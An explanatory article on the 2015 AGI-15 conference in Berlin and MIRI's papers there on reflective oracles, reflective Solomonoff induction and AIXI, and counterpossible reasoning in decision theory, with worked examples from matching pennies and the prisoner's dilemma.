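# AGI-15 in Berlin (2015) and MIRI's papers on reflection and decision theory

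## The conference, its programme and its recordings

The Eighth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-15) met in Berlin from 22 to 25 July 2015. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system with intelligence as broad as a person's, unlike a program that does one job well. Two of the papers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of safe AI. One was about how ideal reasoners, which are mathematical models of perfect prediction and choice, could model others as powerful as themselves. The other was about an old puzzle of decision theory in a new setting: what a deterministic agent, whose program already settles what it will do, can mean by "what would happen if I chose otherwise".

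### The series and its organisers

The AGI conferences began in 2008, out of frustration with the direction of AI research. The field's founders had wanted to build thinking machines. Bieger, Goertzel and Potapov (2015) recount in the preface to the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that when this proved hard, many researchers turned to "smart" applications for specialised domains, until "AI" and "narrow AI" meant nearly the same thing. The conferences were for people who wanted to return to the original goal. AGI-15's *Call for Papers* welcomed work on anything from emotion to robotics, provided that each paper contributed specifically to building AGI. Its list of suitable topics included Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction at the centre of MIRI's first paper.

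The AGI Society runs the series in cooperation with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, according to AGI Society's *AGI-15* (2013), the conference's home page. Ben Goertzel chaired the society's steering committee and the Berlin meeting. Jordi Bieger of Reykjavik University and Alexey Potapov of ITMO University in St Petersburg chaired the programme. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, the ideal agent that MIRI set out to revise, sat on the steering and programme committees.

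Researchers submitted 72 papers. The chairs rejected 14 without review and sent each of the rest to at least two members of the programme committee. They accepted 23 for oral presentation and 19 as posters. One poster was withdrawn, leaving 41 papers in the printed volume. Regular papers could run to ten pages and short communications to four. Both of MIRI's papers are ten pages long.

### Four days in Berlin

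The meeting took place at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities. Wednesday 22 July was mostly for tutorials. The first in AGI-15's *Schedule* was José Hernández-Orallo's, on whether to evaluate intelligent systems by the tasks they perform or by the abilities behind the tasks. Potapov taught the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. The principle is closely related to Solomonoff induction. Goertzel, the roboticist David Hanson and "Sophia the Robot" presented the third tutorial, on connecting AGI systems to humanoid robots. It seems to have been a late change, because the earlier announcement in AGI-15's *Tutorials* listed a session on OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI project, that is not in the final schedule.

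Jürgen Schmidhuber, director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, gave Thursday's keynote, "The Deep Learning RNNaissance". The title puns on RNN, short for recurrent neural network, which feeds its own earlier state back into itself and can therefore handle sequences such as speech. Kurzweil Library's *Deep Learning RNNaissance with Juergen Schmidhuber, PhD* reports that he had recently given the talk a dozen times in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area alone, and that his group's networks won eight international competitions between 2009 and 2012. He also gave the talk at the physics laboratory CERN that November. The abstract, Schmidhuber (2015), *Deep Learning RNNaissance*, similarly says that deep networks, including recurrent ones, had won numerous contests in pattern recognition and machine learning, and that industry now used them widely.

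Frank Wood of Oxford gave Friday's keynote, on probabilistic programming with a language called Anglican. An ordinary program takes parameters and produces an output. In probabilistic programming, the user writes a program that could have generated some observations, and the system infers the parameters from those observations. Wood (2015) explained this in *Probabilistic Programming*, a tutorial at the NIPS machine-learning conference the same year. Because the inference is automatic, a user who can describe how the data might have arisen need not also be an expert in statistics. Wood hoped this would let more people build their own models. Some of the Berlin audience wanted to try Anglican at once, and Wood gave an impromptu evening class from its beginner's guide.

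Besides the keynotes, the programme had seven sessions of contributed talks. Speakers had up to 18 minutes each, and every session ended with a panel discussion of 15 to 25 minutes.

| Session | Date | Theme | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 July | Philosophy of AI | 2 |
| 2 | 23 July | Evaluation | 4 |
| 3 | 23 July | Cognitive Architectures | 3 |
| 4 | 23 July | Methods of Inference | 4, one of them MIRI's on counterpossibles |
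| 5 | 24 July | Universal Algorithmic Intelligence | 3, one of them MIRI's on reflection |
| 6 | 24 July | Time and Resource Bounds | 3 |
| 7 | 25 July | Motivation and Safety | 4 |

The two talks listed here for the first session are inferred from *AGI 2015*, dblp's bibliographic index, which includes two oral papers that belong to none of the other six sessions: Goertzel's on whether there are deep reasons for the pathologies of deep learning, and one by Pei Wang and Patrick Hammer on the assumptions of decision-making models in AGI.

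MIRI's paper on counterpossibles, statements about what would follow if something logically impossible were true, was a slightly odd fit on Thursday afternoon with papers on genetic programming, automated scientific inference and the automatic writing of functional programs. The reflection paper was with more closely related work on Friday morning, beside one by Peter Sunehag and Hutter on making reinforcement learning less complex and one by Eray Özkural on the objectivity of induction. The schedule lists authors but not speakers. MIRI had announced in *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* that Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote both papers, would attend.

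On Friday afternoon the company GoodAI presented its Brain Simulator, a tool for prototyping AI architectures. Two hours of five-minute poster presentations followed, then the awards. The AGI conference's *Prizes* page lists three. Joscha Bach won $1,000 for the best paper, "Modeling Motivation in MicroPsi 2". Abdul Rahim Nizamani, Jonas Juel, Ulf Persson and Claes Strannegård won the $250 student prize for a paper on bounded cognitive resources. Özkural won $1,000 for the best idea, with a paper on the foundations of induction. In 2013 the *Prizes* page had described this award as being for the most creative and scientifically plausible idea about achieving AGI. The choice of a paper on induction suggests that MIRI's subject, if not its particular approach, was well regarded at the conference.

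Three workshops took up late Saturday morning and the afternoon. Frank Bergmann led one on self-reference and self-models, meaning how a system might represent itself. Tony Lofthouse, who works on Wang's reasoning system NARS, described an exchange from this workshop in a post to the NARS mailing list the next day (Lofthouse (2015), in *AGI-Conference 2015 follow up*). Hammer presented a version of NARS with a ready-made concept of "self", and Goertzel objected that children do not seem to acquire a self that way. Hammer replied that NARS could also build the concept from experience, by detecting that its own operations have effects, and that supplying it in advance only makes the learning more efficient. Lofthouse, who was not neutral given his own work on NARS, thought Hammer had the better argument.

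The second workshop came out of a collaboration with the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. AGI Society's *Workshop on Synthetic Cognitive Development and Integrated-Distributed Agency (IDA)* describes its theme as how populations of simple interacting agents might organise themselves into larger minds without fixed goals or tasks. David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, gave the keynote. Goertzel led the third workshop, on the socioeconomic implications of AGI.

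### How others there approached safety

Neither MIRI paper was in the session called "Motivation and Safety". The four papers that were took quite different routes.

"Safe Baby AGI", by Bieger, Kristinn Thórisson and Wang, argued that an AGI will start out in something like infancy and that its makers should pay attention to how they raise it. Lofthouse reported broad agreement in Berlin that there was no practical way to constrain the "nature" of an AGI that has to learn with limited knowledge and resources, and that "nurture" was the workable direction. This is one attendee's impression, and Wang leads the project Lofthouse belonged to. It still marks a real division, because a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason has much less to offer if nobody can settle an AGI's character by design.

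In a four-page paper, Can Eren Sezener proposed inferring human values and using them to design safe AGI. Roman Yampolskiy's paper was about the whole space of minds that someone could design.

Bach's prize-winning paper is more about motivation than safety. Bach argues that a generally intelligent agent cannot come with a fixed list of goals, so it must have a small set of built-in needs from which it learns goals. Each need has a target level and a critical level at which the system may stop functioning. The strength of the urge is the gap between the present level and the target, and its urgency is that gap as a fraction of the distance from the target to the critical level. If the target is 100, the critical level 0 and the present level 30, the urge is 70 and the urgency 0.7. The agent acts on its urges and learns over time which situations relieve them. Bach's claim that thinking can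 alter the agent's goals and priorities but cannot directly change its needs may interest safety researchers.

### The recordings

The AGI-15 schedule has video of all 21 talks in sessions 2 to 7, the panel that closed each of those sessions, both keynotes, the three tutorials, the GoodAI presentation and the posters. Slides accompany 16 of the 21 talks, including both of MIRI's. For the workshops, the schedule has video of Weaver's keynote, one other talk and the discussion from the one on distributed agency, but none from those on self-models and socioeconomic implications.

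For MIRI's work, the panels after sessions 4 and 5 are the interesting part, because specialists in neighbouring subjects had up to 25 minutes in each for discussion directly after hearing the talk. The MIRI slides are also worth reading alongside the papers because they are blunter. In the slides for *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) call the limitation they want to remove "a pretty fundamental flaw", and near the end they remind the audience that the real world contains no oracles of the kind their repair depends on.

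### What MIRI wanted from ideal reasoners

MIRI doubled its core research team during 2015. Interest in the risks of AI had risen after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks. Bensinger (2015) told supporters in the *July 2015 Newsletter* that Nate Soares, who co-wrote both Berlin papers, had just completed one month as executive director. Bensinger also announced a grant of $250,000 over three years from the Future of Life Institute, enough for three workshops and several researcher-years.

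The money was for a research agenda that MIRI had published at the start of the year. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein divide the work into highly reliable agent designs, designs that tolerate error, and the specification of values. The first category covers four topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out), and Vingean reflection (reasoning about an agent cleverer than oneself). The counterpossibles paper falls under decision theory. The reflection paper is closest to realistic world-models, since it criticises the best available ideal reasoners for having an unrealistic picture of the world.

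Fallenstein and colleagues ask what it means to learn optimally in the real world, and they take Solomonoff induction and AIXI to be the closest thing anyone has to a definition. Nobody can build either one, but a definition of perfect performance gives a builder something to measure an approximation against. If the definition fails in some ordinary situation, a practical system modelled on it may fail there too, and more computing power will not help. The situation that concerns them is a world containing other intelligent systems, and their stated aim is a step towards a theory of very intelligent systems reasoning about very intelligent systems.

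Many people at AGI-15 would have started instead from agents with limited time and memory. The sixth session was about such agents, and NARS rests on the view that intelligence is partly for coping with those limits. In the thread that Lofthouse began, Wang, who could not come to Berlin, named AIXI as one of only two rival projects that Wang had criticised in print. MIRI partly conceded the point in its slides, which describe the existing definitions as not exactly right but a large step forward.

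### Machines, oracles and ideal reasoners

Both papers take some standard ideas for granted, and the reflection paper cannot be followed without them.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite table of rules and an endless tape, and at each step it reads one symbol, writes one, and moves one cell. It can compute anything that an ordinary program can, so "machine" and "program" mean the same thing below. Some machines finish and give an answer, while others run for ever, or "loop".

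No program can determine in every case whether a given program will halt or loop forever. The proof is a diagonal argument, a kind of argument used throughout the subject. If all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a grid can record in row n, column m whether program n halts when given the number m. If some program H could fill in the whole grid correctly, one could write another program, D, that takes a number n and uses H to look up row n, column n, which is on the grid's diagonal. If the entry is "halts", D loops; if the entry is "loops", D halts. But D is also a program, so it has its own row, k. Given the number k, D halts exactly when H's entry for row k, column k is "loops". That entry is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist.

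An oracle is an imaginary attachment that answers questions no program can compute, used to ask what would follow if one had the answers. A Turing machine with access to an oracle is called an oracle machine. A halting oracle, for instance, correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. The diagonal argument does not rule this out, because a version of D that consults the oracle is not an ordinary program and has no row in the grid. But the halting oracle covers only machines without a halting oracle. If it also covered machines that consult it, D would have a row in the grid, and the same contradiction would follow.

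Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting a sequence of bits (0s and 1s) one at a time. According to Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented it in the 1960s. In the rough form that Fallenstein and colleagues use, every program that prints an endless string of bits counts as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Before any data arrive, a program of length L bits has a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. This formalizes the old preference for simple explanations. As data come in, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match them. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the total weight of the surviving programs that print 1 next, divided by the total weight of all the survivors.

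Suppose there are only three programs, with made-up lengths. The first is 5 bits long and prints 0 forever. The second is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The third is 15 bits long and prints 010101, then only 1s. At the start, the first program has by far the greatest weight. If the data are 010101, the second bit rules out the first program, but the other two fit all six bits. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−15), a ratio of 32 to 1, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97 per cent. If the next bit is 1 instead, only the third program remains. The real method does the same with infinitely many programs.

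The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter* episode introduces AIXI, Hutter's design, as a mathematical approach to AGI. AIXI adds action by describing an agent that acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. Each hypothesis is now a program for the environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI weighs these programs by length, as before, and drops those that are inconsistent with its history. For each possible course of future action, it calculates the total reward under each remaining program and averages these totals by weight. It then takes the first action of the course with the highest average.

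Solomonoff induction and AIXI are both incomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes them as proposed answers to how one could solve machine learning and AI with infinite computation, and it measures how incomputable AIXI is. AIXI is not even limit-computable, which means that no program can get ever closer to its choices, even if there is no way to tell how close it is. The paper also gives a limit-computable version whose expected reward is within a chosen small margin of the best possible.

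A different defect troubled MIRI, one that infinite computation does not fix. To predict the next bit, Solomonoff induction has to work out what each hypothesis prints next. Some programs loop without printing anything, so it needs a halting oracle to avoid getting stuck on them. The oracle only covers machines that have no oracle themselves, so the hypotheses must all be machines of that kind. The predictor is therefore always more powerful than any of its hypotheses. Its hypotheses do not include a world that contains a second Solomonoff predictor, and AIXI's do not include a world that contains a second AIXI.

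The slides describe one quick repair, in which the oracle accepts machines that consult it but has to meet a weaker requirement. If a machine prints 0 or 1, the oracle must return that bit, and if the machine loops, the oracle may return either. Looping machines then cause no problem. But a machine can still ask the oracle what the machine itself will print, and then print the opposite. This machine never loops, because the oracle always returns something, so the oracle must return the bit the machine prints, which is impossible. The reflection paper avoids this contradiction with a reflective oracle, which may answer such a question at random.

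## Ideal reasoners that can model their equals

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar from the second if the choices match and loses a dollar if they differ. Suppose that both players are AIXIs. AIXI's hypotheses leave out worlds that contain another AIXI, so each player can only fit ordinary programs to its opponent's past moves, with no guarantee that its predictions will ever be good. The Berlin paper's abstract, printed in MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, uses games between two AIXIs as its example of what the old definitions don't cover. AIXI is always more powerful than its environment, which is impossible for a real agent because it is part of its world.

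### Why more power does not help

In *Reflective Oracles*, a companion to the Berlin paper, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) analyze the game when the players are ordinary programs with unlimited time and a copy of each other's source code. Each could try to predict the other by running its program, but then each runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, and neither ever finishes. A cleverer method of perfect prediction couldn't exist either, because a deterministic program has to play heads or tails, and both lead to a contradiction. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second foresees it and chooses tails, but then the first foresees that and chooses tails as well. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction.

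Halting oracles do not help, because the opponent would have one too. The same problem recurs at the next level with a stronger oracle that covers machines with halting oracles. Kusum (2026) states in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that, for any deterministic oracle, the best predictor for the hypotheses at that oracle's level is not computable at that level.

Letting the oracle take questions about machines that consult it doesn't help either if its answers are fixed. The contrary machine asks the oracle what its own output will be and then returns the opposite, so any fixed answer is wrong.

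Game theory's standard solution to matching pennies is to let the players randomise. If both toss fair coins, neither gains from knowing the other's program or from playing differently. A reflective oracle uses the same idea and can randomise its answers.

### The definition

The machines in this theory can flip coins as well as consult the oracle, so their output is a matter of probability. A question to the oracle has three parts: a machine M, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. It means, roughly, "Is the probability that M outputs 1 on input x greater than p?" The answer, O(M, x, p), is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the slides, Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective oracle by two rules:

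- **The "yes" rule:** if P[M(x) = 1] > p, then O(M, x, p) is certain to be 1.
- **The "no" rule:** if P[M(x) = 0] > 1 − p, then O(M, x, p) is certain to be 0.

P[M(x) = 1] is the probability that M outputs 1 on input x when it runs with this same oracle. Where neither rule applies, the oracle may answer either way or at random. Each call is independent, so the same question can get different answers.

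If M outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.7 and no for every p above it. Any answer is allowed at exactly 0.7. If M sometimes loops, the range where any answer is allowed is wider. For example, if M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and loops the rest of the time, the oracle must answer yes below 0.5 and no above 0.7, but can give any answer in between. Kusum uses a slightly stricter version in which the answers switch from yes to no at a single point in that range. In effect, the oracle divides the probability that M loops between the outputs 1 and 0.

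The contrary machine, C, queries the oracle with O(C, x, 0.5) and outputs the opposite of the answer. A standard programming trick lets a machine refer to its own source code. If the oracle returns 1 with probability r, then C outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

If 1 − r is more than 0.5, the "yes" rule makes r equal to 1, so C never outputs 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − r is less than 0.5, C outputs 0 with probability above 0.5, so the "no" rule makes r equal to 0. But then C always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction. So r must be 0.5 for every reflective oracle, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Neither rule applies at that value, so the oracle may toss a fair coin, and C outputs 1 half the time.

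If a machine instead outputs whatever the oracle answers, the oracle can answer correctly in several ways. If it always answers 1, the machine always outputs 1 and the answer is right. Always answering 0 works just as well, and so does tossing a fair coin. Many oracles therefore satisfy the two rules, and their answers differ for machines like this one.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that an oracle can handle infinitely many machines that all query it about one another. The contrary machine illustrates the idea on a small scale, but handling that one machine does not prove the general case.

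For any guess at r, the rules determine which values of r are allowed. If the guess is below 0.5, C would mostly output 1, so the rules require r = 1; if it is above 0.5, they require r = 0. A graph of the required value against the guess therefore runs along the top, drops at 0.5 and continues along the bottom. A consistent oracle needs the required value to equal the guess, which happens where the graph meets the diagonal. If the oracle could only give fixed answers, the graph would have a gap at 0.5 and the diagonal would pass through it. Because the oracle may randomise at a tie, every value of r is acceptable when the guess is 0.5, so a vertical line fills the gap and crosses the diagonal at r = 0.5.

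Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano do this for every question at once. Their guess consists of two infinite lists, one with the probability of a yes to each question and the other with a value for each machine, meant to be the probability that it outputs 1. They then say which revised lists are acceptable, given the guess:

- The answer to a question must be yes if the machine's listed value is above p and no if it is below. At a tie, any probability is acceptable.
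- A machine's value must agree with its next step. If the machine is about to toss a fair coin, its new value is the average of the values listed for the two states it might reach. If it is about to consult the oracle, the listed probability of a yes sets the weights in the average.

A guess that is one of its own acceptable revisions gives a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a guess exists. The theorem requires, among other things, that any blend of two acceptable revisions is also acceptable, so the oracle must be able to randomise. Looping machines need no special treatment, because the value for a machine that keeps returning to the same state only has to equal itself, which is true of any number.

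A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The usual proof that every finite game has one is almost the same argument, with strategies in place of the oracle's answers and best replies in place of acceptable revisions. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano also use games to find an oracle's answers. They take a finite set of questions about machines that consult the oracle a limited number of times, and only on questions in the set, and construct a game whose equilibria supply suitable answers.

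For the contrary machine C, the game has three players. The main player chooses between a sure payoff of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if the copy player chooses 0, and nothing otherwise. The third player plays a variant of matching pennies against the copy player, with payoffs that force the copy player to choose 1 exactly as often as the main player gambles. The more often the main player gambles, the less often the gamble pays. In equilibrium the gamble's expected payoff equals 0.5, so the main player gambles half the time, which is the oracle's answer to C.

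In these finite cases, any method of finding Nash equilibria will therefore find the oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues note that the general proof is non-constructive, so it gives no such method. They later supplied a limit-computable oracle.

### A predictor that belongs to its own hypotheses

To build a version of Solomonoff induction on such an oracle, MIRI had to reconcile hypotheses that print endless strings with an oracle that answers questions about a single bit. Earlier drafts used a more elaborate oracle that could handle whole strings. The forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains the simplification used in the Berlin paper, where a hypothesis is a machine that takes all the bits so far as input and outputs only the next one. The question O(M, x, p) is then about the probability of the next bit given the data x.

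The next problem is looping. Ordinary Solomonoff induction needs to know which programs will get stuck, but the reflective version doesn't. Given any machine M, it builds a replacement, N, that never gets stuck:

1. Start with the threshold p = 0.5 and toss a fair coin.
2. On heads, output O(M, x, p) and stop.
3. On tails, ask for O(M, x, p) anyway and use it to narrow the search. If the answer is 1, move up to the middle of the remaining range above p. If it is 0, move down to the middle of the remaining range below p. Then toss again.

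The table shows the search's first seven thresholds for a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.7. "Chance of stopping" is the probability that N outputs the answer in that row.

| Threshold p | Oracle's answer | Chance of stopping | Total probability of 1 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.625 |
| 0.6875 | 1 | 1/16 | 0.6875 |
| 0.71875 | 0 | 1/32 | 0.6875 |
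| 0.703125 | 0 | 1/64 | 0.6875 |
| 0.6953125 | 1 | 1/128 | 0.6953125 |

Read downwards, the answers are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, which are the first seven binary digits of 0.7 (0.1011001…, with the block 0110 repeating). The chances of stopping are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which are the values of the successive binary places, so N outputs 1 with a total probability of exactly 0.7, like M. N is still running after k tosses with probability 2^(−k), so it is certain to stop eventually.

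Ties don't change the result. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, the oracle may answer the first question either way. An answer of 1 leads to the binary expansion 0.1000…, and an answer of 0 leads to 0.0111…, but both equal 0.5. If M sometimes loops, N outputs each bit at least as often as M does, and the oracle's answers determine how the probability that M loops is divided between 0 and 1.

The predictor then weighs the hypotheses against the data x by rejection sampling. It picks a machine at random, favouring short ones, and makes its non-looping replacement N. It works out the probability that N would have produced x, keeps N with that probability, and otherwise starts again. Once it has kept a machine, it outputs that machine's next bit.

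Suppose there are two hypotheses, a fair coin with a starting weight of 3/4 and a machine that always outputs 1 with a weight of 1/4. The data are 111, which the coin produces with probability 1/8. On each try, the predictor picks and keeps the coin with probability 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/32, picks and keeps the constant machine with probability 8/32, and starts again with probability 21/32. Of the tries that end in a prediction, 8 in 11 use the constant machine. The predictor therefore outputs 1 with probability 8/11 + 3/11 × 1/2, or about 86 per cent, which is what Bayes' rule gives for the same weights.

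All of this uses only coin tosses, questions to the oracle and machines that always stop, so the predictor is the same kind of machine as its hypotheses. Those hypotheses include worlds that contain a copy of the predictor, and it can make predictions about them without getting stuck.

A commenter on *single bit reflective oracles are enough* later pointed out that the construction's rejection sampling works only if a program can calculate the starting weights to any desired accuracy. This rules out weights based on the length of the shortest description of a hypothesis, the usual choice in the theory. The commenter added that the 2016 construction by Leike and colleagues can handle such weights when properly formalised.

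### Convergence, and a world that contradicts the predictor

Fallenstein and colleagues state a theorem that the reflective predictor converges to perfect predictions in any environment that a machine with the oracle can compute. "Perfect" here means having the right probabilities. For a fair coin toss, a perfect predictor assigns heads a probability of 50 per cent, but it can't tell which way the coin will land.

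The reason is a property that Kusum calls dominance. If a hypothesis has a starting weight w, the predictor always gives the data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives them. The surprise of each prediction can be measured in bits, with one bit for giving 50 per cent to what happens and two bits for giving it 25 per cent. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−100), the predictor's total surprise can never exceed that of the true hypothesis by more than 100 bits. Over a million predictions, the excess averages at most 0.0001 bits each. Because the total excess is limited however long the data go on, the predictor's probabilities must eventually approach the true ones.

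The hardest case in the slides is an environment that always outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. According to the slides, one could do this to a real predictor. An ordinary Solomonoff predictor would assign the wrong bit a higher probability every time, unless it considered both bits equally likely. It would never learn the pattern, because none of its hypotheses describes such an environment.

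For the reflective predictor, the contrary environment is one hypothesis among others. Its weight is small at first, and the predictor makes mistakes, each of which takes weight away from the hypotheses that favoured the wrong bit. Suppose the contrary hypothesis has reached 60 per cent of the weight, and the rest put the probability of a 1 at 0.6 on average. If the environment outputs 1 with probability e, the predictor's probability for 1 is 0.6e + 0.24. If this were above 0.5, the environment would have to output 0, so e would be 0 and the predictor's probability would be only 0.24. If it were below 0.5, e would be 1 and the probability would be 0.84. Both are contradictions, so the predictor's probability is exactly 0.5 and e is about 0.43. As the contrary hypothesis gains weight, e also approaches 0.5, so the environment comes to behave like a fair coin and the predictor's probability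 becomes accurate.

### Reflective AIXI and Nash equilibrium

A reflective version of AIXI needs environments that respond to actions. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* defines such an environment as a machine that takes the whole history of actions and observations, plus any part of the next observation it has already produced, and outputs the next bit. The agent learns about its environment in the same way as the predictor and chooses actions based on their expected reward.

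An agent cannot compare its actions simply by simulating them, because the environment may contain another agent that is simulating it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoid this problem by having the agent ask the oracle one question. For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, they define a machine E that computes the payoff from each action and outputs 1 with probability (payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1) / 2. This probability is above 0.5 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks whether E outputs 1 with a probability above 0.5, and takes the action that matches the oracle's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If action 0 is worth 0.8 and action 1 is worth 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. Because the agent asks only one question, it always finishes, and other agents can safely include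 it in their own calculations.

Two such agents can play matching pennies, with heads as action 1, a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. The first player wants a match and chooses heads with probability a, while the second wants a mismatch and chooses heads with probability b. Heads is worth b to the first player and tails is worth 1 − b, so the first player's E outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1) / 2 = b. The same calculation gives 1 − a for the second player. If b is above 0.5, the first player must choose heads, so a is 1. But then 1 − a is 0, so the second player must choose tails and b is 0, which is a contradiction. If b is below 0.5, a is 0 and b must be 1, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent values are a = b = 0.5, the game's one Nash equilibrium.

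Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that, in general, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle obeys its rules on the questions they ask. Neither agent has to be told that it is in a game, because each treats the other as an ordinary part of the environment. In standard game theory, the players have to be listed separately from the rest of the world and allowed to randomise, whereas here the randomness comes from the oracle.

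The slides make a more cautious claim about reflective AIXI, that it "roughly" plays a Nash equilibrium if it learns that it is in a world with others like it. It may not learn this, because unlike a predictor, which sees the data whatever it does, an agent learns only about the actions it tries, and it may never try the ones that would correct a mistaken belief.

Matching pennies is also an unusually easy case because it has only one equilibrium. Suppose two drivers approaching each other both want to choose the same side of the road. This game has three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or both toss a coin. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano show that for every equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. Two drivers with a "left" oracle pass safely, while two with a "coin" oracle crash half the time, even though both pairs run the same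 programs. The drivers' expectations match because they share an oracle, so the theory doesn't explain how drivers come to expect the same thing, which is often the difficult part in practice.

An equilibrium can also be a bad result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium of a single round, so these agents betray each other even when they are exact copies. Each calculates the effect of changing its own choice while holding the other's fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this standard assumption can be inaccurate when the players' strategies are functionally related, as those of two copies are.

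### No oracles in the real world

A commenter on *single bit reflective oracles are enough* wrote versions of the reflective predictor and agent in Haskell, and reported that they were unpolished but passed the compiler's type checks. Nobody can run them as intended because there is no real reflective oracle for them to use.

A program's output is a mathematical fact, and an agent with a reflective oracle can find out the exact odds of each output, even for a program as complex as itself. A real system trying to predict an equally powerful rival will run out of time and have to guess. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore say that real systems will need to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. This is the problem of logical uncertainty on MIRI's research agenda, and reflective oracles do not solve it.

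Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano still see a use for the idealisation. Real agents differ from AIXI in having limited computing power and in being part of the world they reason about. Modelling an agent that has unlimited computing power but is part of its world could help researchers tell which of an agent's difficulties come from each difference.

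## What a deterministic agent means by "if I chose otherwise"

Two identical agents with a reflective oracle betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma, because each varies its own choice while holding the other's fixed. MIRI's second Berlin paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), is about whether this is the right way to compare actions. It takes the simplest case, a deterministic program in a deterministic world. To choose well, the program has to compare the one action it will take with alternatives that its own code rules out. Asking what would happen if it took one of those alternatives is a little like asking what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5.

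One long-standing answer is evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule of choosing the action one would most like to learn one had taken. An agent following EDT works out how likely each outcome is, given each action. This calculation fails for a deterministic agent that knows itself well enough, because such an agent assigns probability zero to every action it will not take, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined.

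Adding a little randomness does not fix the problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), the longer version of the paper, describes an agent that takes its best action only if cosmic rays have damaged it. Learning that it had taken the best action would be bad news, so EDT may favour a worse one.

### The dilemma between copies

The standard theory among philosophers is causal decision theory (CDT), in which an agent chooses the action with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. Judea Pearl's causal graphs make this precise. Each node is a variable, and arrows run from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if the agent took some action, one cuts the arrows leading into the action's node, sets the node to that action and recalculates everything downstream, leaving all other variables unchanged.

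Soares and Fallenstein object that a real agent's action is not a single node, because it comes from many transistors. If some choices take so much computation that they might overheat the machine, a graph that leaves out the transistors may omit this risk. But their main objection is to what CDT recommends in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents who know they are identical. The table gives one agent's payoffs.

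| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. The CDT agent holds p fixed, so its expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 if it defects. (The paper at one point calls p the probability that the opponent defects, but the sums are only correct if p is the probability of cooperation.) Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so the agent defects. Its copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

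Soares and Fallenstein prefer updateless decision theory (UDT). As they use it here, a UDT agent chooses the output of its decision algorithm that has the best consequences, counting its effects everywhere the algorithm runs. Both players run the same algorithm, so each gets 2 if it outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect". The UDT agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates, even if it doesn't care about its copy.

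CDT's answer depends on considering cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen. UDT avoids those cases but still requires reasoning about something impossible. If the algorithm in fact outputs "cooperate", then "the algorithm outputs 'defect'" is mathematically false, and a statement about what would follow if it were true is a counterpossible.

### The case for defecting

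Many decision theorists, among them David Lewis, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, think it is rational to defect against one's own copy, because the agent has no influence over what the copy does. Defecting gets the agent 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects, so someone who could see the copy's choice would advise defecting either way.

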